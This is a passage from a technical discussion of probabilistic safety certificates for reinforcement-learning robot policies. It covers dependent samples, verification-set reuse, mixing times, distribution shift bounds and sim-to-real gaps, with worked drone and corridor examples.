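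The limit on the damage from an attack can carry over to a new environment. The smoothing formula depends only on J, ρ and σ, and Pedley and colleagues' layer-based bound depends on the network, the size of the rewards and the discount factor. Neither involves the transition probabilities, so both hold in any environment with the same reward limits and discount factor. The policy's performance there without an attack is still needed, and a verification set can supply it.

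For example, suppose a tester adds the smoothing noise, runs the policy in the verification environments and certifies a success probability of 0.58 in at least 95% of new environments. For attacks with ρ = σ/2, the sharper formula lowers 0.58 to 0.38, so the smoothed policy would succeed at least 38% of the time under any such attack in at least 95% of new environments, with the same confidence. CAROL's certificates can't be extended this way because each one depends on a learned model of a single environment.

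## What happens when the sampled environments are not independent?

The bounds so far assume independent draws, so the chance of missing the worst fraction ε of environments falls to (1 − ε)^N after N draws. If the N draws are all copies of one randomly drawn environment, that chance stays at 1 − ε, however large N is.

In published experiments, a computer usually draws the parameters of each environment separately, so the draws are independent. Environments in physical tests may not be. For example, a drone flown on several days encounters a new environment each day, but the weather is often similar from one day to the next.

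The K-of-N theorems also assume that errors in the lower bounds are independent. Reusing the same random seeds in every simulated environment breaks this assumption, because a lucky set of seeds can make many bounds too high at once. With N = 300 and β = 0.0001, the chance of two or more wrong bounds is 0.04% if the errors are independent, but it could be as high as 1.5% if they aren't, which exceeds the whole allowance of η = 1%. The tester can either use new seeds in each environment or lower β to 0.00001. With the lower β, the union bound limits the chance of any wrong bound to 0.3% under any form of dependence.

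### Clustered environments

Suppose a tester checks ten corridors in the same building on each of 30 days. If the weather makes all ten floors alike, the 300 environments are really 30 groups of ten copies. With performance known exactly, the bound rises from 0.015 to

ε = 1 − 0.01^(1/30) = 0.142.

A tester who overlooks the clustering will still claim 1.5%. If J varies continuously between groups, the consequences are:

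| Groups | Copies in each | Correct ε at 99% confidence | Real confidence of the 1.5% claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 3 | 4.5% | 78% |
| 30 | 10 | 14.2% | 37% |
| 10 | 30 | 36.9% | 14% |
| 1 | 300 | 99% | 1.5% |

The remedy is to set N to the number of independent groups, which is valid even if the environments in a group are not exact copies. The first corridors from each of the 30 days are independent draws, so a certificate with N = 30 is valid for their lowest score. The lowest score of all 300 corridors is no higher, so the certificate is valid for that score as well.

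The other 270 corridors still provide some information. The lowest scores from each of the 30 days are 30 independent draws, so the same ε also applies to whole days. With 99% confidence, all ten corridors would reach J̃ on at least 85.8% of new days.

Counting only groups is often too cautious. For example, suppose that 6% of days are stormy, that each corridor has a 50% chance of being oily on a stormy day, and that no corridor is oily otherwise. Overall, 3% of corridors are oily. The chance that a sample of 30 days with ten corridors each contains no oily floor is 15.7%, which is the chance for about 61 independent corridors. Survey statisticians use a simple formula for this effective sample size:

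N / (1 + (n − 1)c),

where n is the group size and c is the correlation between two members of a group. Here c is 0.48 and the formula gives 56. But it describes the precision of averages, and c is usually only an estimate, so it is a guide to planning and not a basis for a certificate.

The most serious case is a sample drawn from a single group. Suppose oily floors occur only in winter and a tester picks one season at random for all 300 checks. Three times out of four, the sample will contain no oily floors, and a certificate with ε = 1.5% will be false. Game levels from one generator setting have the same problem if new levels will also come from other settings.

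Some departures from identical, independent draws are harmless. For example, a tester might divide the possible winds into 300 equally likely bands and draw one wind from each. The chance of missing the bad environments is then a product of 300 factors that average 1 − ε, so it is at most (1 − ε)^300.

### Choosing a policy on the verification set

Dependence can also arise between the policy and the environments. Suppose a team tests 20 finished policies on the same 300 environments and certifies the one with the highest J̃. As with training scores, the highest score is likely to be partly due to luck. If the 20 policies are equally good and their scores are independent, the selected policy's certificate is false 18% of the time instead of 1%.

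If the team fixed all 20 policies before verification, it can divide η by 20. The bound becomes

ε = 1 − 0.0005^(1/300) = 0.025,

compared with 0.015 for one policy. With 1,000 policies it would be 0.038. Alternatively, the team could choose the policy on 100 of the environments and certify it on the other 200. This gives ε = 0.023 and allows any amount of tuning on the first 100, but the choice itself is less reliable.

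In the drone paper, Schnitzer and colleagues report results for the best-performing policy on each benchmark. If they chose that policy by its verification scores, they would need this correction too, but it would be small. With five candidates, the simple bound rises from 1.5% to 2.1%.

The correction doesn't work for adaptive tuning, in which the team looks at the verification results, adjusts the reward or the network, and tests again. Each new policy then depends on the sampled environments, so a valid correction has to cover every policy that the team could have reached if the results had been different, not just the policies it tried.

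Sometimes the team can count the policies it could test. If it learns only "pass" or "fail" in each of ten rounds, and the results affect nothing else, there are at most 1,023. Dividing η by 1,023 gives ε = 3.8%. But if the team sees a pass or fail for each of the 300 environments, a single round has 2^300 possible outcomes, and dividing η by that number gives ε = 51%. The team can't do even this calculation without a record of who saw which results.

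### Retraining on failures

Verification often reveals failures that would be useful for training. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, turn this into a procedure for a single environment:

1. Train a policy, then record 1,000 runs and label each one safe or unsafe.
2. Compute a lower and an upper bound on the probability of an unsafe run, along with a strict and a generous estimate of the region of safe states.
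3. Use a generative model to find states that lie between the two regions.
4. Continue training from starting states whose runs led to such states.
5. Compute the bounds again for the new policy.

On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the two bounds fell from 0.11 to 0.09 and from 0.41 to 0.18. On CartPole, they fell from 0.21 to 0.10 and from 0.48 to 0.15. With ordinary training instead of steps 3 and 4, the final bounds were 0.20 and 0.45 on Ant and 0.21 and 0.43 on CartPole.

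The final bounds must come from new runs of the retrained policy, because the old runs used the policy as it was before retraining. The new runs should also begin from the ordinary starting states, since runs from the states chosen for retraining would show how the policy behaves in those cases rather than in normal use. The paper's main text does not specify which starting states the final runs used.

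The formula for the bounds also seems to lack a term. With one adjustable parameter and no unsafe runs, it gives a bound of zero, while the theorem it is based on gives 0.7% for 1,000 runs at the same confidence. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the targeted training helps than that the final probabilities are correct.

The same loop is riskier with a set of verification environments, because a team may be tempted to reuse them. Suppose nine of 300 corridor days are oily. The team retrains on those nine and certifies the new policy on the other 291. If the retraining didn't help, J̃ is 0.590 with a claimed ε of 1.6%, but the true risk is still 3%. The 291 days are not a fair sample, because the team removed every oily one. Generated environments can't replace the missing days, because a generator designed to find failures doesn't sample from the environment distribution.

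Whenever verification results have influenced the policy, the team needs fresh environments for the next certificate. It can add the old ones to the training set. Repeating this until a certificate looks good enough gives the team several chances to get a false one. One solution is to allow η/2 for the first verification set, η/4 for the second, and so on, so that the total stays below η. With 300 fresh environments per round, ε is then 1.8% in the first round and 2.7% in the fifth.

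### Several runs in one environment

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 crossings on each of 300 independently drawn corridor days and wants to certify the probability that a single crossing on a new day succeeds. The true probability is 0.833, the mean of J. If all 300,000 crossings were independent, the measured success rate would have a standard error of 0.0007. The actual standard error is 0.0085, about 12 times larger, because all the crossings on one day share the same floor. The effective sample size is therefore about 1,900 independent crossings.

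Schnitzer and colleagues explain in the corridor paper that runs in the same environment are independent only given that environment. They therefore allow just one run per environment for a certificate about the next episode. If 250 of 300 crossings succeed, each in a separately sampled environment, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the success probability is 0.777 at 99% confidence.

This rule is stricter than necessary for a success probability. The tester can average the 1,000 results from each day. The 300 daily averages are independent and have the success probability as their mean, so an inequality for scores between 0 and 1 applies to them. Averaging helps little, however, because the limiting factor is the number of days rather than the number of crossings. For a measured average of 0.833, empirical Bernstein gives a lower bound of 0.764 with 300 days, which is worse than using one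 crossing per day. With 3,000 days it gives 0.820, compared with 0.817 from single crossings.

A certificate for expected performance can use every run because it treats randomness within a day separately from randomness between days. The runs on each day determine that day's L, and they only need to be independent given the floor. The certificate then combines 300 independent days, each with one J and one L. The number of runs can vary from day to day.

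Even within a day, the runs may not be independent. For example, a drone's battery may drain from one flight to the next. The tester can prevent this by recharging it before every flight. But if the wind rises during the afternoon, the day no longer counts as a single environment.

### Steps within a run

When a tester learns an interval MDP by treating the steps of a run as independent trials, the number of trials can depend on their results. The usual justification for assuming independence, which *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) also gives, overlooks this. It is based on the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

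For example, suppose a robot returns to a certain state with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it for good. If it visits the state H times in one run, the outcomes must be H − 1 returns followed by one departure, so H determines all of them. The estimated probability of returning, (H − 1)/H, averages 0.31 over many runs instead of 0.5.

*Variance Reduction Methods for Sublinear Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes the same point with another three-state example and restates a solution by Strehl and Littman. Their argument works as if someone had written a long list of random next states for each state and action before the run, and each visit used the next entry. The entries are independent, and the run determines only how many of them the tester sees. An interval computed from any fixed number of entries therefore misses the true probability no more often than its confidence level allows.

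The actual number of visits isn't fixed, so the tester needs a further step. There are several options:

- Use the union bound over all possible counts, as *Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2013) does. If the count can be anything up to 10,000, α becomes 10,000 times smaller. In the drone model, Hoeffding's half-width for 10,000 observations rises from 0.033 to 0.039.
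- Fix a number M in advance and use only the first M visits. *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process* (2026) notes that the next states after those visits are independent if the agent is certain to keep returning. If it makes fewer than M visits, the tester can use the interval from 0 to 1.
- Use an inequality designed for random counts, such as the one in *On the Sample Complexity of Vanilla Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023).
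- Draw a fixed number of next states directly from a simulator for every state and action. Schnitzer and colleagues mention this as an alternative source of data in the parameter-learning paper, but a physical robot can't provide it.

The drone paper's intervals include none of these corrections, so their stated β is not strictly proven. The effect is probably small in practice, because the counts come from many separate runs and vary little relative to their size. Dependence between the intervals for different transitions is not a problem, because the union bound already allows for it.

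### PB-SAC and the mixing time

PB-SAC works with the rewards along a run, so its bound has to allow for dependence between steps. Zitouni and colleagues do this through the mixing time, roughly the number of steps after which the starting state no longer has much influence on the current state. For m long runs with rewards between 0 and R_max, the margin is

R_max √(τ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(√2/β)) / (m(1 − γ²))),

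where τ is the mixing time multiplied by a correction factor. Since τ is under the square root, a value 100 times larger makes the margin ten times larger. With 100 runs, γ = 0.99, β = 0.1, a divergence of 10 and R_max = 1, discounted returns lie between 0 and 100, and the margins are:

| τ | Margin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 80 |

A tester could also treat each run as a single observation. Separate runs in one environment are independent, so the ordinary PAC-Bayes inequality applies to their returns without any mixing time. Its margin here is 28, so the new bound is tighter only if τ is below about 120.

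Nobody knows τ exactly for a complex robot. Zitouni and colleagues estimate it from how quickly the correlation between rewards decays as the steps get further apart. Overestimating τ loosens the bound but keeps it valid, whereas underestimating it may make the certified return too high. To avoid underestimating τ, they also check correlations between features of the state and never let the estimate fall during training. On HalfCheetah, they tried fixed values of τ from 1 to 1,000 and report that the certificates remained meaningful even when τ was much too large.

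Even with these precautions, the estimated mixing time τ can be too short. For example, a robot might switch occasionally between two ways of walking that earn the same reward but carry different risks of a fall, and an estimate based on rewards could miss this slow switching. The confidence 1 − β does not account for errors in τ. The correction factor also matters, because τ is about 620 if the influence of the starting state decays exponentially with a time constant of 100 steps. By the paper's definition, τ is at least 4, so the smallest values in the HalfCheetah test were too low for any robot.

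### Detecting dependence

A tester can start by looking for repeated parameter values, shared random seeds and environments with a common source. If the environments have dates or group labels, the tester can also use the scores to detect less obvious dependence.

A simple check is to split 300 environments by date into two halves and see which half the lowest scores fall in. If the order of the environments doesn't matter, each low score is about equally likely to be in either half. The chance that the seven lowest are all in the second half is then 0.7%, whatever the distribution of J, so such a result would suggest that conditions changed during the tests.

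To check for dependence within groups, the tester can compare the spread of the group averages with the spread after randomly shuffling environments between groups. If the real averages are more spread out than nearly all the shuffled ones, performance depends on the group. The tester can also leave out one group at a time, compute J̃ from the others and count the shortfalls in the omitted group. Shortfalls concentrated in one or two groups suggest that N should be the number of groups. A test with few groups may miss even strong dependence, so if the environments came in groups, it is safer to set N to the number of groups whatever the test result.

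None of these checks can detect a condition that all the environments share. If a tester collects all 300 in one dry summer, every split will compare dry days with other dry days. The tester can discover the problem only by reviewing how the data were collected or by testing in another season.

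## Does a certificate still hold when deployment differs from the sampled environments?

Certifying a drone in summer and flying it in winter changes the environment distribution. Certificates of this kind don't cover such a change, although the term "distribution-free", which is often used to describe them, can suggest that they do.

A certificate holds for any environment distribution, provided that the distribution is the same in sampling and in deployment. The tester doesn't need to know the distribution or assume that it has a particular shape. The proof for the lowest score assumes that each verification environment has at least an ε chance of coming from the worst fraction ε. In deployment, those bad environments may be more common, and the verification set gives no information about how much more common.

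Published checks rarely test whether a certificate holds when deployment differs from the sampled environments. In the drone paper, Schnitzer and colleagues drew each of the 15 wind parameters from a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 10 (mean 0.167). For a ground vehicle with two unreliable radio channels, they used uniform distributions from 0.75 to 0.95 and from 0.55 to 0.85. The 1,000 fresh test environments came from the same distributions as the verification environments. The evaluation sets in the corridor paper, with ten million runs per benchmark, also came from the certified distributions. These tests check the mathematics and the code, but not whether a certificate transfers to other conditions. In the corridor paper's conclusion, Schnitzer and colleagues list transfer from simulation to reality as future work, along with building a measured amount of distribution shift into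 the guarantee.

### Policies that need the environment's parameters

A certificate can fail even if the distribution stays the same, because the policy may lack information in deployment that it had during verification. Rickard and colleagues give an example in a comparison with an earlier method by Badings and colleagues (2022). That method computes a separate optimal policy for each of 200 sampled environments and takes the lowest score as J̃. With η = 0.00001, the risk bound is 0.056, the same as for a single policy fixed in advance.

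This bound is correct, but it guarantees only that, in at least 94.4% of new environments, some policy will reach J̃. To find the policy for a new environment, the operator has to know that environment's parameters and solve the whole model again before the flight.

Rickard and colleagues measured the risk with and without this knowledge. For the second measurement, they computed a policy for one draw of the parameters and ran it on another draw from the same distribution:

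| Drone benchmark | J̃ | Risk bound | Measured risk, parameters known | Measured risk, policy from another draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform wind | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.003 | 0.749 |
| "x-neg" wind | 0.198 | 0.056 | 0.002 | 0.802 |
| "y-pos" wind | 0.564 | 0.056 | 0.003 | 0.755 |

The policies for other draws probably failed so often because a route that suits one wind can lead into obstacles in another. The effect was smaller on the other benchmarks, where the measured risk without the parameters was at most 0.12. Including the three drone cases, this risk still exceeded the bound in six of the nine cases that finished within the time limit.

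A single policy that works without the parameters, such as the gradient-trained one, avoids the problem but has a lower J̃ (0.195 instead of 0.301 in uniform wind).

The same issue affects some of the corridor paper's results. On Cheetah and Walker, simulated running and walking robots, the policy receives the robot's mass and body size as inputs, so the certificates apply to a robot that is given the correct values. If a real robot has to estimate its mass, the tester should use the same estimates during verification so that the scores include the effect of estimation errors.

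### Two corrections for a known shift

Suppose deployment changes only how often each environment occurs, while the policy's J in any given environment stays the same. Let A be the set of environments in which J is below J̃. If the certificate is correct, A has probability at most ε under the sampled distribution.

If no environment is more than M times as likely in deployment as in sampling, then A is at most M times as likely too. The risk in deployment is therefore at most

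Mε.

For the drone's risk bound of 0.027 and M = 3, this gives 0.081.

Alternatively, suppose that the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most d. No event's probability can then differ by more than d, so the risk in deployment is at most

ε + d.

With d = 0.05, the drone's bound rises to 0.077. Both corrected bounds hold with the same confidence, 1 − η, because they are valid whenever the original certificate is correct.

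In the corridor example, 3% of days were oily, and discarding ten of 300 environments typically certified J̃ = 0.590 with a risk of at most 6.6%. If the robot moves to a building where 9% of days are oily and correspondingly fewer are dry, the true risk is 9% and the original claim is false. Here M is 3 and d is 0.06, so the corrected bounds on the risk are 19.8% and 12.6%. Both are valid, so the tester can use the lower one.

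More data can offset a factor of M. To keep the risk in deployment below 2.7% when M = 3, the tester needs ε = 0.9%. That takes 510 environments instead of 169 if the tester knows the performance in each environment exactly and discards none. But no amount of data from the sampled distribution can bring ε + d below d.

Both corrections become weak when many parameters shift at once, even if each shifts only moderately. Suppose each of the drone's 15 wind parameters actually follows a Beta(3, 10) distribution, so that its mean is 0.231 instead of 0.167. For one parameter, M is 6 and d is about 0.25. For all 15 together, M is 6^15, or about 470 billion, and d is at least 0.54. The first correction then gives a vacuous bound, and the second gives a risk bound above 56%.

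### Guessed limits and unsampled environments

A corrected certificate is only as reliable as its value of M or d. If the tester guesses d = 0.06 for the new building but 15% of its days are oily, the bound of 12.6% is false. The tester cannot detect the mistake from the verification data, because they all come from the old building. Choosing a larger d doesn't solve the problem, since the tester still has no evidence that it is large enough.

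The tester can sometimes estimate the shift without flying at the deployment site, for example from a weather service's wind records for that site over many years. But if the drone can fly there, it may be easier to compute a new bound from environments sampled at the site. If performance in each environment is known exactly, 58 environments drawn from the deployment distribution give a risk bound below 7.7% at 99% confidence, with no assumption about the shift.

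A certificate is harder to correct when deployment includes environments that the original distribution could never produce. Suppose the new corridor sometimes floods, which raises the slip probability to 0.5 and lowers J to 0.031. Flooded days had probability zero in the old building, so no finite M exists. The correction with d still works if d includes the share of flooded days, but only because it counts all of them as failures. If every day is flooded, d is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

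No method can do better from the verification scores alone. Two policies could behave identically on dry, wet and oily floors, while one stops safely in a flood and the other walks on. Their verification scores would have the same distribution, so any certificate based only on those scores would treat them alike. (A rare kind of environment that the distribution could have produced, but which happens to be missing from the sample, is different. The risk bound ε already allows for it.)

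*Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems* (2025) uses the scenario approach to limit the losses when electric cars used for energy storage leave. It notes that provable guarantees are extremely hard to obtain without some connection between the sampled and deployed distributions.

### Certificates for a whole set of distributions

Researchers usually assume a limit on the distance, by some measure, between the distribution of sampled environments and the deployment distribution. A certificate then has to hold for every distribution within that limit, a set called a ball.

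In an extension of PAC-Bayes control, Majumdar and colleagues used a ball defined by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They first bound the failure rate c under the training distribution in the usual way. The certified failure rate in deployment is then the largest c′ for which

kl(c′ ‖ c) ≤ B,

where B is the limit on the divergence of the deployment distribution from the training distribution. The same step works for a violation risk. With B = 0.0819, the value in their experiment, the drone paper's bound of 2.7% would rise to 11.4%.

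The experiment again used the simulated ground vehicle, this time with cylinders between 0.1 and 1.1 metres in radius. All the obstacles in one environment had the same radius. The training distribution favoured small radii, while the deployment distribution was uniform, which made the average obstacle 0.11 metres larger in radius. The table gives failure rates, with the measured values estimated from 100,000 environments:

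| Training environments | Certified for the whole ball | Measured after the shift | Certified by training on the shifted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 27.6% | 8.1% | 17.0% |
| 1,000 | 23.8% | 8.0% | 13.8% |
| 5,000 | 19.7% | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| 10,000 | 18.5% | 8.0% | 9.6% |

The certificates for the ball are sound here but loose, mostly because of the ball itself rather than a shortage of data. The true failure rate without a shift was about 5.5%, and applying the formula to that figure still gives about 17%. The bound has to cover a shift that makes exactly the failing environments more common, whereas the actual shift only made obstacles somewhat larger. Sampling 500 environments from the deployment distribution gave a better certificate than sampling 10,000 from the original one (last column).

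Majumdar and colleagues also report ordinary certificates for the original distribution, which don't allow for a shift. The certified failure rate was 10.7% with 500 training environments and 7.0% with 5,000. Even policies trained on the larger obstacles failed about 8% of the time in environments with those obstacles, so the 7.0% figure probably would not have held after the shift. The 10.7% figure might have held, but only because it was loose. A certificate that holds after a shift is therefore weak evidence that the method can handle shifts.

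The limit B was exact because the team chose both distributions, and small because the whole environment shared one radius. If ten obstacles had independent radii with the same two distributions, the divergence would be ten times as large. A certified failure rate of 7.0% without a shift would then rise to about 55%.

#### Distances that allow new environments

The KL divergence, M and d all compare how often the same environments occur. Now suppose every floor in the new building is slightly more slippery, so that p is 0.03, 0.11 or 0.21 instead of 0.02, 0.1 or 0.2. The two distributions have no environment in common, so M and the KL divergence are infinite and d is 1, even though the corridor has hardly changed.

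The Wasserstein distance handles this case better because it measures how far the environments must move to turn one distribution into the other, which here is 0.01. The type-1 distance is the average movement under the best matching, and the type-∞ distance is the largest.

A tester can use the type-∞ distance by replacing each environment's score with the lowest J of any environment within a distance ρ. If no environment moves further than ρ, the risk bound ε stays the same and only J̃ falls. In the corridor, a wet day's score falls from 0.590 to 0.89^5 = 0.558, which is its true value in the new building.

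With the type-1 distance, a few environments may move a long way. If the average movement is w, Markov's inequality limits the share that moves further than ρ to w/ρ, so the risk bound becomes

ε + w/ρ.

For w = 0.001 and ρ = 0.02, the risk bound rises by 5 percentage points. A larger ρ reduces this increase but also lowers J̃. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) bounds the probability that a system's path leaves a predicted region. Its bound includes a similar term, which depends on the ratio of the Wasserstein radius to the size of the perturbations used to build the region.

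The advantage over M and d comes from knowing how performance varies between similar environments. In the corridor, the formula (1 − p)^5 describes this variation. But for a robot that might clip an obstacle, a tiny change in the environment could turn success into failure.

*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) uses the structure of the controlled system to bound the loss of performance under a type-1 shift. The bound depends on a number that limits how strongly the system can amplify disturbances. For linear systems whose dynamics don't change over time, the controller and its certificate can be optimised efficiently. The method also allows costs with no upper limit, which earlier PAC-Bayes work on control usually excluded. Robots with cameras or contact forces are generally not linear, so this optimisation doesn't apply to them directly.

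The tester still needs a value for the Wasserstein distance. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) assumes this value is known. It describes a safety filter that follows the normal policy for as long as possible, then switches to a backup policy. The filter's guarantee requires the true distribution to lie within a type-∞ Wasserstein ball of known radius. An operator who sets the radius too low loses the guarantee, as does a tester who guesses too low a value for d.

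*Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) derives part of the limit instead. It proves that a fast controller, which continually corrects the robot's motion, keeps the distribution of the robot's state within a certain Wasserstein distance of the planned one. For the robot's surroundings, the paper uses independent samples and a bound on the distance between the sampled and true distributions. Together, the two bounds give a safety guarantee at each step for which the planner finds a feasible plan, but they don't guarantee that it will always find one.

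Measuring the distance accurately from samples takes many more samples when environments have many parameters. In general, with N samples and D parameters, the error of the sampled distribution shrinks roughly as N^(−1/D) if D is greater than 2. With the drone's 15 parameters, halving the error would take about 33,000 times as many samples.

### Reweighting and mixing samples

The ratio w(E) is environment E's likelihood in deployment divided by its likelihood in sampling. If the tester knows this ratio for each environment, not just its limit M, they can reweight the verification set. A simple way is to keep each environment with probability w(E)/M. The environments that remain are independent draws from the deployment distribution, so the ordinary certificate applies to them.

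With 300 environments and M = 3, about 100 remain and ε is 4.5%, almost the same as multiplying the original 1.5% by 3. Reweighting may give a higher J̃, though, because the environment with the lowest score may be rare in deployment and drop out. If the weights are wrong, the remaining sample also has the wrong distribution. Even with correct weights, it lacks any environments that the original sampling could not produce.

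Mixing simulated and real environments removes the need to guess M, but in the following example the simulated environments add nothing to the certificate. Suppose that each of 300 verification environments has a 10% chance of being real and is otherwise simulated. A real environment can then be at most ten times as likely in deployment as in the mixture, so M = 10 and the risk bound is 15.2%. The 30 or so real environments alone would give a lower risk bound, 14.2%, and a J̃ at least as high.

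Simulated environments are more useful for training, as in the synthetic priors of Agarwal and colleagues. Their target environments, the drone's obstacle courses and the robot arm's mugs, were also simulated, although the team calls them "real-world". The bound therefore covers new simulated environments of the same kind, and applying it to a physical robot requires a further step.

### Measuring the gap between simulator and hardware

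A simulator's physics can be wrong even when its mix of winds, floors or objects is right. J for the same nominal environment then differs between the simulator and the real robot. The corrections with M and d rely on J staying the same, so they don't cover this difference.

*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) measures the gap between the simulator and the real system by comparing single movements. The tester draws N pairs of a starting state and a control input, tries each pair on both systems, and records the largest difference. The formula is the same as for the lowest score, so with 300 pairs the tester can be 99% confident that a new pair will exceed the recorded difference with probability at most 1.5%. A tester could then check whether the policy still succeeds in the simulator under disturbances of that size.

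The guarantee applies only to pairs from the distribution that the tester used. A policy's actions affect which inputs come up, so it may spend most of its time in states that the tester seldom drew. Even if every step were an independent draw from the right distribution, a limit that fails 1.5% of the time would hold for all 100 steps in only 22% of 100-step runs.

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) instead bounds the gap separately for every state and input. Between the tested points, it relies on Lipschitz constants, which limit how quickly the behaviour can change from one state to the next. The guarantee therefore covers the whole state space and does not depend on which states the policy visits. But the bound requires valid constants, which may be hard to obtain for a robot that makes and breaks contact with objects.

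#### Paired trials

Another approach compares simulated and real performance on whole tasks. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) discusses two earlier methods of this type. In the first, by Vincent and colleagues, the tester assumes a limit on the gap between simulated and real performance and subtracts it from a certificate based on many simulated runs. The result is valid only if the assumed limit is correct, and a cautious limit weakens the certificate. For example, allowing for a gap of 10 percentage points lowers a certified success rate from 95% to 85%, even if the true gap is 2 points.

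SureSim, the other method, estimates the correction from paired trials. For example, a robot moves a red box from the same starting position in the simulator and in reality, and the tester records the difference in outcome. In its simplest form, the method estimates real performance by taking the average result over many simulated runs and adding the average of the real result minus the simulated result in each pair.

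Pairing real trials with simulated ones helps more when the difference between their outcomes is more predictable. Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of real trials and the tester can run 100 of them. Without a simulator, the standard error is 4 percentage points. If the simulator wrongly predicts success in 4% of trials and is correct in the rest, pairing reduces the standard error to 2 points, about what 420 real trials would give without a simulator. If the simulator also succeeds 80% of the time but its outcomes are unrelated to the real ones, the standard error rises to 5.7 points, and the tester would do better to ignore the simulator.

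The 2026 paper points out that SureSim works best with a simulator whose difference from reality is constant. A simulator that always underestimates placement error by 3 centimetres is harmless, because comparing paired simulated and real trials corrects for the difference. A simulator that is right on average but unpredictably wrong in each trial is of little use.

Paired trials don't require a guess about the gap, but the real trials have to come from the deployment distribution. If the team tests only red boxes on a clean table, the correction covers only those conditions. The result also applies only to average performance. To bound the violation risk r in the same way, the tester would need repeated real runs in each of many real environments to get a lower bound on real J in each one.

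### Hardware trials

Majumdar et al. and Agarwal et al. also moved their policies from simulation to hardware for real-world trials. Neither team retrained the policy on the hardware, and neither adjusted the certificate for the gap between simulator and robot.

| Robot | Certified success rate | Successes in real trials | Lowest true rate consistent with the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | 88.6% | 18 of 20 | 72% |
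| Robot arm | 94.6% | 29 of 30 | 85% |

The last column is a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound at 95% confidence, assuming independent trials. The trials don't rule out a true success rate about 17 percentage points below the certified figure for the drone, or about 10 points below for the arm. If the drone's true rate is 90%, showing that it is above 85% would take about 150 flights.

The drone trials also simulated the depth sensor. The 75-gram drone had no obstacle sensor, so a motion-capture system tracked the drone and the obstacles, and a computer calculated what a depth sensor with 40 rays would have measured. Before training, the team had fitted the simulator's model of the drone to flight data. The flights tested whether that model was accurate enough at 2 metres per second, but not whether the policy could cope with the noise and blind spots of a real depth sensor.

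The arm used a real depth camera, so its trials covered more of the system. It made 30 attempts in three rounds, with the same ten mugs in every round but a different random draw of the policy, and failed only once, in the third round. If the arm could never lift 10% of the mugs in deployment, a random sample of ten would include none of those mugs 35% of the time.
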